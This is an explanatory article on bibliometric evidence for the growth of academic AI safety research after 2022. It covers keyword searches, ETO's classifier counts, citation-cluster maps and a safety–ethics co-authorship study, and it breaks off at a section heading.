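# Bibliometric evidence on the growth of academic AI safety research after 2022

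## How the growth of a research field is counted

Bibliometrics is the study of research through counts of publications, citations, authors and keywords. Several teams have applied it to AI safety, which is, loosely, research meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. By some counts, the share of AI research that deals with safety has barely changed since 2022, while by others it has multiplied many times. The results differ mainly because the teams searched different collections of papers and defined "safety" differently.

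Most bibliometric studies of AI safety research treat 2022 as the dividing line because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year, giving the general public access to a capable language model. Papers take months to write and review, so ChatGPT had little or no effect on publication counts for 2022, and 2023 is the first year that could show one.

### Four choices

A count starts with a corpus, the set of papers that a team searches. The corpus might be a commercial database of journals and conference proceedings such as Scopus, the accepted papers of a few conferences, or arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review or without it. No corpus is complete, and each one overrepresents certain kinds of work.

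The team then has to define AI safety. A narrow definition includes only work on misalignment (systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend), misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems. A broad definition includes most work on making AI reliable, robust, explainable or fair in use. A study of racial bias in a loan-scoring model counts only under the broad definition.

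The third choice is a tool for applying the definition, since a hundred thousand abstracts are too many to label by hand. The simplest is a keyword query, which returns every paper containing certain phrases. It takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it misses papers that use other words. A trained classifier is a statistical model that learns from papers people have already labelled. A team can also give a large language model the definition together with each title and abstract and ask for a label. Citation clusters are groups of papers that cite one another heavily, whatever words they use, and the team decides which clusters are about safety. ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, has described the steps behind its own count. Its colleagues wrote a deliberately broad definition, labelled articles with it over several rounds, and built a classifier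 to label articles the same way. ETO asks readers to treat the resulting numbers as estimates, since no objective definition exists to check them against.

The last choice is whether to report a count, a share or a growth multiple. A count is the number of safety papers in a year. A share is that count divided by the number of all papers in the corpus that year. A growth multiple is a later count or share divided by an earlier one. In an invented example, one topic grows from 10 papers to 60 and a larger one grows from 2,000 to 4,000, while the corpus doubles. The small topic has a growth multiple of six and has gained 50 papers. The large one has doubled and gained 2,000 papers, but its share is unchanged. Someone could honestly report either explosive growth or stagnation from this corpus, and readers can learn very little from a multiple without its starting count.

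### A field with no category of its own

The first three choices are easy for the many subjects whose papers are already sorted, such as number theory, which has its own arXiv category. AI safety does not have one. arXiv's *Category Taxonomy* divides computer science into about forty categories, and safety research can fall into several of them. The machine learning category, cs.LG, covers "robustness, explanation, fairness", cs.CY (Computers and Society) covers computer ethics and public policy, and cs.CR covers security. A paper on making language models refuse dangerous requests could reasonably go in any of these, or in cs.CL, the category for language processing.

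Conference topic labels are also a poor way to count AI safety papers. The 2026 *Call for Papers* for ICLR, one of the three leading machine-learning conferences, lists "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy" as one topic and the visualization or interpretation of what models learn as another. Counting the papers under the first topic would include privacy work unrelated to dangerous AI and miss most of the research on how models reach their outputs, which many safety researchers regard as central.

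Fairness, privacy, robustness (a model's ability to keep working on unusual, shifted or deliberately hostile inputs) and interpretability (the study of how a model reaches its outputs) each had a research community before the safety label spread. In 2019 the subject areas at NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, already included "Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency" and "Adversarial Learning". People in these areas had their own vocabulary and often did not want to call their work safety. Whether to include them in a count is disputed, and the choice affects measured growth because these areas were already large early on. A count that includes them starts from a high base and shows a modest growth multiple, while one that excludes them starts from a base so small that almost any increase produces a large multiple.

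Researchers may relabel continuing work as "safety" without a matching change in what they study. Counting words does not distinguish this relabelling from new research.

### What errors do to a total

Recall and precision measure the mistakes that every tool makes in identifying safety papers. Recall is the fraction of safety papers that the tool finds. Precision is the fraction of papers it labels "safety" that are about safety.

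In a hypothetical corpus of 100,000 papers, 2,000 are about safety. A tool with 80% recall finds 1,600 of them and misses 400. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 98,000 papers, it adds 980 false positives. The team then reports 2,580 safety papers, but only 62% of them are about safety. Precision is this low, even though the tool handles 99% of irrelevant papers correctly, because irrelevant papers outnumber safety papers 49 to 1.

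In symbols, if $S$ is the true number of safety papers, $N$ the size of the corpus, $r$ the recall and $f$ the fraction of irrelevant papers that the tool wrongly flags, the reported count $R$ is

$$R = rS + f(N - S)$$

The second term grows with the corpus, regardless of whether safety research grows. If the other 98,000 papers double to 196,000 while safety papers stay at 2,000, the tool still finds 1,600 safety papers but now wrongly flags 1,960 others. The reported count rises 38%, from 2,580 to 3,560, even though the number of safety papers has not changed. Using shares instead of counts only partly corrects the error. The true share halves, from 2% to about 1%, while the reported share falls from 2.6% to 1.8%, so the team would see a decline but understate it.

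Recall can also change over time. Suppose the tool found only half of the 2,000 papers in the first year, because many authors still described the work in other terms, but found 80% once "AI safety" had become a common phrase. Even if the corpus stayed the same, the reported count would rise from 1,980 to 2,580, or 30%, purely because the vocabulary changed. A precision figure measured once, on papers from one period, is therefore weak evidence of a trend. To rule the problem out, a team would have to label a random sample from each year by hand, including papers that the tool rejected.

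### An early count: Juric and colleagues

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, made one of the earlier attempts to describe the field quantitatively, but their data end just before the years in dispute. In January 2020, the three University of Zagreb researchers searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work published from 1985 to 2019. They used thirteen separate queries, including ones for explainability, interpretability, fairness, privacy, "adversarial examples", AI ethics, AI policy, value alignment and reward hacking (a system scoring well on its stated objective in ways its designers did not want). They adjusted the wording until about 90% of a sample of results was on topic. They called this figure purity, which is usually known as precision, and did not report recall.

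They found strong growth since 2015, with interpretability and explainable AI as the most important source. Ethics, adversarial robustness and value alignment also grew strongly, while fairness and privacy grew only slightly. AI policy had almost no literature until 2018. Interruptibility (whether people can safely switch a system off) and reward hacking, the topics closest to a narrow definition of AI safety, received much less attention.

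The journal with the most technical safety articles was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249. Among algorithms, the most frequent keyword in the collection was deep learning (1,910 uses), followed by decision trees (1,017), a type of model that is easier for people to understand. Under a narrow definition of AI safety, the literature behind the trend seems to be mostly explainable machine learning, with a little alignment research. The team was open about its scope, and the result makes sense under a broad definition.

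Tuning queries for precision can also make them miss relevant papers. A paper matched the explainability query if it contained "explainable" along with "AI", "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence". To match the value alignment query, it needed "value alignment" or "alignment problem", along with both "artificial" and "ethics". Plenty of technical work on alignment never mentions ethics, so recall was probably much lower for alignment than for explainability. The relative sizes of the topics therefore depend partly on the search strings.

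Juric and colleagues listed most of the weaknesses themselves. Queries can overcount or undercount. Much safety thinking appeared on preprint servers or in blog posts and their comments, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in the field, had chosen not to publish most of its work. The number of places to publish was also rising, which matters for the trend because the team plotted raw counts of papers per year. AI research as a whole was expanding in those years, so these counts can't show whether the field grew faster than AI research or at the same rate.

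### Choosing a denominator

After 2022, conference growth inflates raw paper counts much more. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted 4,998 papers in 2022 and 12,249 in 2025, about two and a half times as many. A topic that stayed at 1% of accepted papers would have grown from 50 papers to 122. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 valid submissions that year and accepted 5,290. This acceptance rate was in line with earlier years, so the programme grew because submissions did.

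Growth on arXiv varies widely by subject. In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, fitted growth trends to monthly submissions. Between January 2022 and November 2025, the number of papers not listed under computer science grew by 8% a year, close to arXiv's long-run rate. The AI categories grew much faster, but their rates differed greatly from one category to another.

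| arXiv papers | Yearly growth, January 2022 to November 2025 | January–September 2026 against the same months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No computer science listing | 8.1% | 27.6% |
| All computer science | 24.2% | 33.0% |
| Machine learning (cs.LG) | 17.7% | 25.3% |
| Language (cs.CL) | 44.1% | 19.2% |
| Artificial intelligence (cs.AI) | 46.6% | 42.7% |

At these rates, cs.AI triples in about three years, while cs.LG grows by about 63%. If safety papers on arXiv tripled over the same three years, their number would have fallen slightly relative to cs.AI but risen by more than 80% relative to cs.LG. Either category could be described as "AI research". Part of the gap between the two growth rates may reflect changes in labelling. Contaldi counted every paper listed in a category, including those whose main category is something else, and authors may have become more willing to add the cs.AI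 label.

His analysis also complicates the use of ChatGPT's release as a starting point. When he used the data to estimate the dates of two turning points after the pandemic, the earlier fell in mid-2022, some months before ChatGPT, and he could not separate it from the recovery after a pandemic-era dip. The later one came between December 2025 and February 2026, after companies had released models able to carry out long research tasks with little supervision. It was strongest outside computer science, especially in mathematics, and did not appear in cs.AI or cs.CL. A count of safety papers from 2022 into 2026 therefore spans two changes in how many papers people write, neither of them specific to safety.

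The type of corpus can matter even more than the category. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, compared computer science preprints on arXiv with formal publications in DBLP, a bibliography of the field's journals and conferences. From 2010 to 2023, the number of arXiv papers grew 12.3-fold and the number of DBLP papers 2.0-fold. Some of the difference arose because a growing fraction of authors in DBLP also posted preprints. A subfield whose researchers adopt arXiv late will seem to surge there when they do. Li and colleagues ended their main DBLP comparison in 2023 because papers from later years were still being added. Counts from a database with such a lag tend to fall in the final years, which could easily be mistaken for a decline in the field.

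A field's paper count can grow because more people publish or because each person publishes more. If each paper carries one unit of credit, split equally among its authors, then the number of papers equals the number of authors times the average credit per author. By this measure, the increase in authors explains 98.9% of the growth in arXiv computer science between 2022 and 2025. However, roughly three-quarters of the authors who first appeared in arXiv computer science between 2010 and 2024 had published before, so an author's first paper in a corpus is weak evidence of a new researcher.

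In response to rising submissions, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month from 1 October 2026, as a stopgap. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced the limit, reported 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The limit seems to have had little early effect on volume. Contaldi saw no reduction in the first three weeks, and *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions for October. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026) reported a 36.5% rise in computer science submissions over the first ten months of the year, counting only papers with computer science as their main field.

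An earlier rule may affect counts of safety papers more. Singh (2025) noted in an essay for the research institute Data & Society that, since 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted surveys and position papers only with proof that a journal or conference has accepted them after peer review. Anyone comparing the number of safety papers on arXiv in 2024 and 2026 has to allow for the missing surveys and position papers. The effect would be largest in the parts of the field that rely more on argument than on experiments.

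## Counts across all published research by a trained classifier

The often-repeated figure that only 2% of AI research is about safety comes from ETO, part of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ETO publishes its counts in the Research Almanac, a public dashboard with a page for each research topic. Juric and colleagues searched databases with keywords, whereas ETO trained a classifier and ran it over the Merged Academic Corpus. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the corpus combines records of more than 280 million articles from five sources, including arXiv and OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work. If an article appeared first as a preprint and later in a journal, ETO counts it once, under the earlier year.

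### From a written definition to a classifier

Under ETO's definition, an article is about AI safety if its main subject is making AI systems do their intended job in real-world use with "minimal adverse side effects". This includes robustness, explainability and bias as well as alignment, but excludes most privacy research. The side effects must result directly from a deployed system, so an article on how AI might eventually destabilize governments would not count. If an article's subject is unclear, it is excluded by default.

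ETO staff then read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. Some were general AI articles from the corpus, and others came from conferences, workshops and open-source repositories with a connection to safety, so the sample was not random. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time.

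ETO used weak supervision to get more training data than people could label by hand. Staff write many simple rules, called labelling functions, that each mark an article as about safety, mark it as not about safety, or leave it unmarked. One rule might mark an article as about safety if its title contains "adversarial examples". Software then combines the results into a provisional, or "weak", label for articles that nobody has read.

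ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles to the annotated ones and put 15% of the total into a development set, 15% into a validation set and 70% into a training set. Staff used the development set to choose 83 labelling functions, each with at least 74% precision on that set. Of these, 69 checked an article's title, abstract, venue or publication year for words, text patterns or date ranges. The other 14 used groups of articles with similar wording. An average of about five functions assigned a label to each development article, and the labels conflicted for roughly a tenth of the articles.

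ETO used the weak labels to train a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weighs an article's features to estimate the probability that it belongs to a category. It then applied this model to all the English-language AI articles in the corpus. ETO had already identified those articles by filtering the corpus with a separate model, trained on the subject tags that authors choose on arXiv. Any safety article missed by that filter can't enter the count. Articles on AI by lawyers or philosophers seem most likely to be missed, since they least resemble typical arXiv papers.

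### What the validation scores measure

On the validation set, the safety classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 76.3%, close to the scores of some of CSET's other classifiers. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) reported F1 scores of 77% for cybersecurity and 79% for chip design and fabrication, but 93% for the development of large language models.

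It would be a mistake to conclude that 73% of the safety articles in the Almanac are about safety, because the validation set was very different from AI research as a whole. ETO also reported an F1 of 82.5% averaged over the two categories, which implies 88.7% for the non-safety articles. This is enough to work out the mix. If $p$ is the fraction of validation articles that were about safety, the classifier wrongly flagged $0.294p$ and missed $0.202p$, so

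$$\frac{2(1-1.294p)}{2(1-1.294p)+0.496p}=0.887$$

which gives $p \approx 0.31$. About 31% of the validation articles were therefore about safety, and the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the others. Across all AI articles it flags only 2% to 3% in total, so its error rate there must be far lower than 13%. Presumably the validation set contained many articles that were close to the boundary, while most AI articles are easy to reject.

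The precision of the published count could be higher or lower than 73%. ETO's first count found about 30,000 safety articles among 1.2 million AI articles. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the AI articles, about 12,000 of the 30,000 would be false positives. ETO warns that the model sometimes produces false positives but gives no rate for the full corpus.

The 75% agreement between annotators also looks weaker given that two people who each labelled 31% of articles as safety at random would agree 57% of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement is about 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, assuming that a similar share of the 256 articles were about safety. Some of the classifier's "errors" are probably articles on which informed people disagree.

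ETO releases its label for every article in OpenAlex as a dataset that it updates monthly, so outsiders could check a sample from each year by hand. ETO's *Documentation* for its OpenAlex overlay describes the dataset.

### Publication year as a clue

ETO gave publication year as an example of a clue that might separate safety articles from others, and its list of labelling functions shows that it used the year. ETO does not say how many of the 83 functions used it, which years they covered or whether the final model also receives the year as an input.

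A rule about dates is circular in a study of growth, although it can help to label individual articles because an AI article from 2020 is more likely to be about safety than one from 2010. Suppose one labelling function votes "safety" for every article published after 2019. If two borderline articles from 2018 and 2021 have nearly identical abstracts, the later one is more likely to get a safety label. A final model that receives the year would learn this difference directly. One that receives only the text could still learn it indirectly, because words that became common after 2019 would appear more often in articles labelled as safety. In both cases, the classifier's counts would show some growth even if the research had not changed.

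The effect of the date functions depends on their cut-off years. A function that voted against everything before 2015 would treat all the years in the published counts alike. It also seems unlikely that dates explain most of the growth, since the date functions cast only one or a few of several votes. Safety articles grew 315% between 2017 and 2022 while AI articles grew 121%, so the year effect would have to nearly double the 2022 count relative to the 2017 count to account for the whole gap. ETO could settle the question by removing the date functions, retraining the model and publishing both series.

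The classifier's age may bias the trend the other way. ETO had described the classifier publicly by June 2023, and the corpus's change log mentions no retraining since. Aiken and colleagues warn that keyword searches can become outdated, and so can labelling functions that look for keywords. The classifier could therefore miss more of the recent work on language models, which often uses newer terms.

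### Three editions

ETO has released three versions of its safety count, each covering six years. *The state of global AI safety research* covered 2017 to 2022, *Still a drop in the bucket* covered 2018 to 2023, and *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* moved the window to 2019 to 2024 in 2026. The 2026 announcement included no new headline figure for safety, but ETO's tables list 11,829 safety articles with a US author and put the US share at 21%, which implies a world total of about 56,000. The figures for China imply almost the same total. ETO's matching tables for all AI research imply about 1.85 million articles.

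| Years covered | Safety articles | Growth, first to last year | Share of AI articles | US share | China share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | 2% | 40% | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | about 2% | 30% | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (calculated) | not stated | about 3% (calculated) | 21% | 12% |

ETO singled out an especially big jump in 2023. Its corpus has the same kind of lag as DBLP, and its rule of thumb is to treat the latest two years as possibly incomplete. The lag therefore can't have created the jump and may have hidden part of it. The extra 15,000 articles in the second edition don't measure 2023 alone, because the window also lost 2017 and ETO keeps adding articles to earlier years as its sources supply them.

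### How a field can quadruple and stay near 2%

Growth of 312% means that the last year had 4.12 times as many articles as the first. Safety's share of AI research rises much less because AI research is also growing. ETO's *The state of global AI research* provides the comparison for the first edition, putting the total at about 1.2 million AI articles, with growth of 121%. Safety articles therefore multiplied by 4.15 and AI articles by 2.21, so safety's share rose by a factor of 1.88 in five years.

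The 2% figure hides this rise because it pools all six years. It divides all safety articles from 2017 to 2022 by all AI articles from the same period, so it falls between the low share at the start and the higher share at the end. If both totals grew at constant yearly rates, the share would have been about 1.7% in 2017 and 3.2% in 2022. Rounding also lowers the figure, since 30,000 out of 1.2 million is 2.5%. The second edition again gave "about 2%", but this is poor evidence that the share had not changed, because both figures are rounded averages over overlapping periods.

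In the 2019–2024 tables, nine countries appear in the top ten for both AI safety research and AI research as a whole, and safety research grew faster in all nine.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Safety growth | Growth of all AI articles | Safety share of the country's AI articles | Share in 2024 relative to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 35% | 4.5% | 1.2 times |
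| China | 6,772 | 365% | 119% | 1.5% | 2.1 times |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 43% | 3.9% | 1.7 times |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 48% | 3.2% | 1.5 times |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 212% | 1.2% | 5.1 times |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 43% | 3.4% | 1.7 times |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 11% | 2.9% | 1.9 times |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 70% | 2.5% | 1.6 times |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 14% | 1.6% | 2.0 times |

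The last two columns are calculated from ETO's figures. They suggest that safety's share of AI research grew modestly in the US, where it was already highest, and about doubled in China.

India's 1,481% growth is mostly a result of its small starting count. At a constant yearly rate of growth, its total of 2,327 articles implies about 65 in 2019 and a little over 1,000 in 2024. The same calculation for the US, which grew 66%, gives about 1,500 and 2,500. By these estimates, annual output rose by roughly 1,000 articles in both India and the US between 2019 and 2024, and by about 1,700 in China.

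### Why the US share fell

The US share of safety research falls from 40% to 21% across the three editions, but at least part of the drop comes from changes in method. In the edition covering 2018–2023, the US has 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. In the next edition, covering 2019–2024, it has only 11,829. If US output was growing, replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the total.

ETO had revised the corpus between these two editions, and its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* lists two relevant changes. First, ETO removed Web of Science, a commercial database, which reduced the number of publications in the corpus by about 7%. ETO found this loss fairly uniform across regions and fields, so it would lower the US count without changing the US share much. Second, ETO introduced a new system for matching authors to organizations and countries. This added more than 3.5 million country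 affiliations but also corrected errors, and ETO warned that some publication counts had fallen as a result.

A rough calculation, with 7% fewer publications and about 1,000 more US articles in 2024 than in 2018, puts the US share under the old matching at around 24%. So perhaps three of the nine points the US share lost between the second and third editions come from the new matching, and the other six from the world total growing faster than the US count.

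It is unclear which countries gained the share that the US lost. China's share was 12% in all three editions, despite its growth of 365% in the latest window. Between the first two editions, before the new matching, the combined share of the US, China and Europe fell from 71% to 60%. Either the rest of the world's share rose sharply in a single year or more articles had no recorded affiliation. The latest tables provide some evidence for the second explanation. The ten leading countries account for 57% of safety articles but 69% of all AI articles, as would be expected if affiliations were missing more often for safety articles. China's figure has a further problem because the count omits articles that appeared only in Chinese, and the corpus now covers fewer China-based journals than it once did.

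Growth rates within one edition are more reliable than comparisons between editions because they at least use the same matching throughout. The top-ranked institution also changed, from Google for 2018–2023 to Carnegie Mellon University for 2019–2024. Carnegie Mellon had 646 articles in the later period, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. The US lead is larger among the most-cited tenth of safety articles, where 30% have a US author and 16% a Chinese one, but the US figure has also fallen, from 58% in the first edition.

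### The 2% figure in the press

The news outlet Semafor, which had exclusive early access to ETO's first edition, reported the 2% figure in April 2024. Its story contrasted the amount of talk about AI safety with the amount of research, and said the figure raised questions about public and private priorities. It added that safety made up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones between 2017 and 2021. Semafor noted that ETO had used a broad definition of safety, and disclosed that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, is a prominent advocate of AI safety.

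Other outlets also reported the figure. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* called work on present-day risks, including deepfakes and bias, "arguably insufficient". Axios used ETO's data in a story on 3 May 2024 that was mainly about China overtaking the US in many AI fields, according to CSET's *Inside the AI research boom* (2024). The text of that story on OODA Loop, a technology news site, lists safety last among research areas, after computer vision (32% of AI research), language processing (11%) and robotics (15%).

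Semafor's writer used the figure to argue for more research funding. He thought it made little sense to propose strict AI regulation without also calling for a massive increase in grants for AI research, including computing power for academics. He wrote that elected officials who cared about safety would probably achieve more by funding basic AI research than by passing a comprehensive AI bill. His argument was for funding AI research in general, which could lower the share devoted to safety. He also gave the opposite reading, that 30,000 papers is a lot for such a young technology, and asked how many papers on car safety anyone had written before the Model T.

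The 2% figure cannot settle this disagreement, because there is no agreed share that a field should devote to safety, and a count of articles does not measure spending or work that companies don't publish. Semafor noted that OpenAI was not a major contributor in ETO's data, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that more and more of the company was thinking about safety.

ETO calls its numbers estimates and warns that people with a more specific idea of AI safety may have a different body of research in mind. The share of research relevant to loss of control is probably well below ETO's figure, because the count includes much work on bias, explainability and ordinary robustness. The broad definition is also a problem for DailyAI's complaint, since the 2% already includes research on bias. The first edition's coverage ended in 2022, so the figure that the press reported in 2024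 described research from before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

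## Maps built from citations and co-authorship

A classifier that uses titles and abstracts, like ETO's, depends on authors' word choices. Citations depend on them less, because researchers tend to cite the work they build on even when that work uses different terms. CSET analysts have used citations to look for AI safety research since before ChatGPT was released, and a more recent study used co-authorship to see which researchers work together.

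### How the Map of Science groups papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) builds its Map of Science by dividing the Merged Academic Corpus into clusters. It starts from a network in which each article is a point and each citation is a line between two points. The Leiden algorithm tries many ways of dividing the network and keeps the one with the highest modularity, which means that articles cite their own cluster much more than other clusters. The search is partly random, so two runs can put the same article in different clusters. To reduce this problem, ETO runs the algorithm five times and ignores any citation whose two articles share a cluster in fewer than three of the runs. It then runs the algorithm again, breaks up clusters of fewer than 50 articles and moves their articles to the clusters they are most closely connected to.

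A citation map groups papers without anyone having to name a topic in advance. If one group of researchers writes about "adversarial examples" and another about "evasion attacks", their papers can still end up in the same cluster because they cite each other. Both CSET studies still used keywords to pick out the relevant clusters from the many thousands on the map.

### Eight clusters from before ChatGPT

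In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for clusters of research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, a system learns its goal from people's behaviour or feedback instead of following one its designers wrote down.

They chose 25 search phrases and found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained one of the phrases and at least half were about AI. They then read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept 13. Finally, they judged a random sample of papers from each of the 13 and dropped the clusters in which fewer than 40% were relevant, leaving eight.

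| Area | Subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, tampering with training data | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to interpret | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
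| Reward learning | Robots learning from people and working with them | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour and feedback | 1,352 | 81% (56% in the appendix) |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% (59% in the appendix) |

The clusters hold 15,197 papers, of which roughly 12,500 are relevant by these estimates. The largest cluster is almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail.

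Of the three areas, robustness grew fastest. Its clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014, and growth accelerated around 2017. Interpretability also grew rapidly in the late 2010s, while reward learning had a larger base and grew more steadily. The US led in all three. China's output rose quickly in robustness between 2018 and 2020 but lagged far behind in interpretability, where the European Union was a close second. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's 2016 privacy law may have helped, since it raised the prospect of a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions.

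Clusters that were mostly about AI held over 1.9 million papers, and the eight safety clusters held about 0.8% of those papers. This is well below ETO's later figure of 2%, but the two are hard to compare. The eight clusters leave out fairness and any safety papers elsewhere on the map, but they include robotics research whose authors mostly weren't thinking about safety. Toner and Acharya thought the safety label was an awkward fit for reward learning.

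They also found a ninth cluster, the closest on the map to a narrow definition of AI safety. They judged 41% of its 1,268 papers, or about 520, to be relevant. Too few of the papers were about AI for the cluster to qualify for the main count. Its most-cited work was Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near*, followed by "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that turned worries about advanced AI into technical research problems. The rest was a mixture of philosophy, futurism and studies of public opinion. Around 2021, research on the risks of very capable AI seems to have been a small part of a loosely related literature, while robustness and interpretability each had clusters of thousands of papers.

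### Choosing clusters by a different vocabulary

Toney and Probasco (2023), in *Who Cares About Trust?*, searched the map for papers on trustworthy AI. NIST, the US standards body, uses this label for AI that is reliable, safe, secure, explainable, private and fair. They found that 322,209 AI papers from 2010 to 2021, or 14% of all AI papers, used at least one of 13 terms from NIST's risk framework. Many of these papers were irrelevant. For example, papers on AI for food security also contain the word "security".

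The clusters helped to separate papers about these topics from papers that only mention them. "Reliability" appeared in AI papers across 15,103 clusters and "safety" in 9,120, which suggests that researchers throughout AI use these words in passing. "Fairness" appeared in only 958. Toney and Probasco kept the 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers used one of the terms, and checked that the central papers in each were relevant. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* counted 29,858 articles in the 18 clusters over five years and found that most of these clusters were growing faster than three-quarters of the clusters on the map.

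That total is very close to the 30,000 safety articles in the first edition of ETO's Almanac, partly by coincidence. The 18 clusters include several on privacy, which the Almanac mostly excludes, and three on tricking face or iris recognition systems.

Judging by cluster numbers, only four of the eight clusters in Toner and Acharya's earlier study are among the 18. The three reward learning clusters are all missing, presumably because NIST's list has no term like "human feedback". Although citations determine how papers are grouped, analysts still use keywords to decide which groups count as safety research.

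In three clusters that expanded from around 2017, the share of papers using a NIST term rose before 2022. It went from 25% to 57% in adversarial attacks, from 42% to 63% in explainable AI, and from 24% to 45% in federated learning, a way to train one model on data that stays on many separate devices. These increases matter for measuring growth because a search for the terms would have found a larger share of each cluster's papers over time. If the adversarial attacks cluster kept the same subject throughout, such a search would have overstated its growth by a factor of about 2.3.

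Neither study shows much about how often the different areas cite one another. Toner and Acharya gave no figures. Toney and Probasco charted citations between their 18 clusters and thought some were strongly connected, but they drew a line between any two clusters with more than four citations in a year, which is a low threshold for clusters with thousands of papers. Their list of the ten papers that the 18 clusters cited most is a little more informative. Five come from the adversarial attacks cluster, three from explainable AI and two from federated learning. One of the five, "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", helped introduce adversarial examples and also discusses how interpretable a network's internal parts are, so robustness and interpretability share at least some of their early literature.

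### Newer versions of the map

Using data up to 2022, the Emerging Technology Observatory identified prominent, fast-growing clusters of AI safety research. Their themes included data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection (noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data). These are all established subjects that count as safety mainly under a broad definition.

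ETO's *Red-hot topics in AI research* used a later map and a stricter filter but found similar safety and security clusters. They covered gender bias in large language models, manipulation of face recognition, and models that leak their training data.

ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* found that by 2026 a cluster called "Security and Safety of Language Models" was among the 50 fastest-growing of nearly 92,000. This is good evidence of a surge after ChatGPT, but the ranking doesn't give the number of papers in 2022 or now.

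Researchers also cannot simply extend the older series. In December 2025, ETO began grouping articles by similar wording as well as by citations, because some citation clusters had mixed unrelated subjects. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* warns that the new clusters do not correspond one-to-one to the old ones. The clusters now also depend partly on vocabulary, and avoiding that dependence was an advantage of using citations.

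A more basic problem is that clusters are slow to reflect new fields. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), only articles more than 1,000 days old help define its clusters, and it last defined them in 2025. The boundaries therefore rest on work published up to about the end of 2022. ETO assigns each newer article to the existing cluster it is most closely connected to. A line of research that began in 2023 can't form its own cluster until the next full update, and until then it will look like growth in an older line of research.

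The map also doesn't show why a cluster grew. Acharya (2022), summarising the earlier brief for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, asked what had caused the growth and how meaningful it was. A few influential papers, or events such as conferences, might have started it. New funding, new researchers and established researchers changing subject would all produce the same rise in publications.

### Safety and ethics authors

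*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined whether AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller describe AI ethics as focused on present harms such as social bias, and they concluded that there is a "schism" between the two fields.

Their corpus has 102,329 papers from the 2020–2025 proceedings of twelve conferences: four on machine learning, five on language processing and three on ethics or on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They wrote lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. In a test on 225 papers, the keywords matched 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but with false positive rates of 41% and 56%. So they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each paper by its main topic, which left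 6,442 papers.

Two people checked 120 of the filtering decisions and agreed on 111, a high rate of 92.5%. The study reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but this figure is the same as the raw rate, so it seems to be uncorrected.

The labels are less reliable than the filter. Gemini gave each paper a category, but Roytburg and Miller labelled papers by keywords instead. They called the 2,874 papers with only safety keywords "pure safety", the 2,959 with only ethics keywords "pure ethics", and the other 609 "mixed". An author's label combines the scores of all their papers.

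The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", while the ethics list includes "transparency". A fairness paper whose abstract mentions validation is therefore classed as mixed, and so are its authors. The safety label is also fairly broad, since it includes robustness and explainability, as Silva and Oduro (2026) note in *Whose Safety?*.

Roytburg and Miller started with 20,690 authors and dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564. They classed 1,233 of these as pure safety, 1,003 as pure ethics and 2,328, or 51%, as mixed. A schism is a strange finding when most authors are mixed, although stray keywords probably inflate that category.

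### What the 83.1% measures

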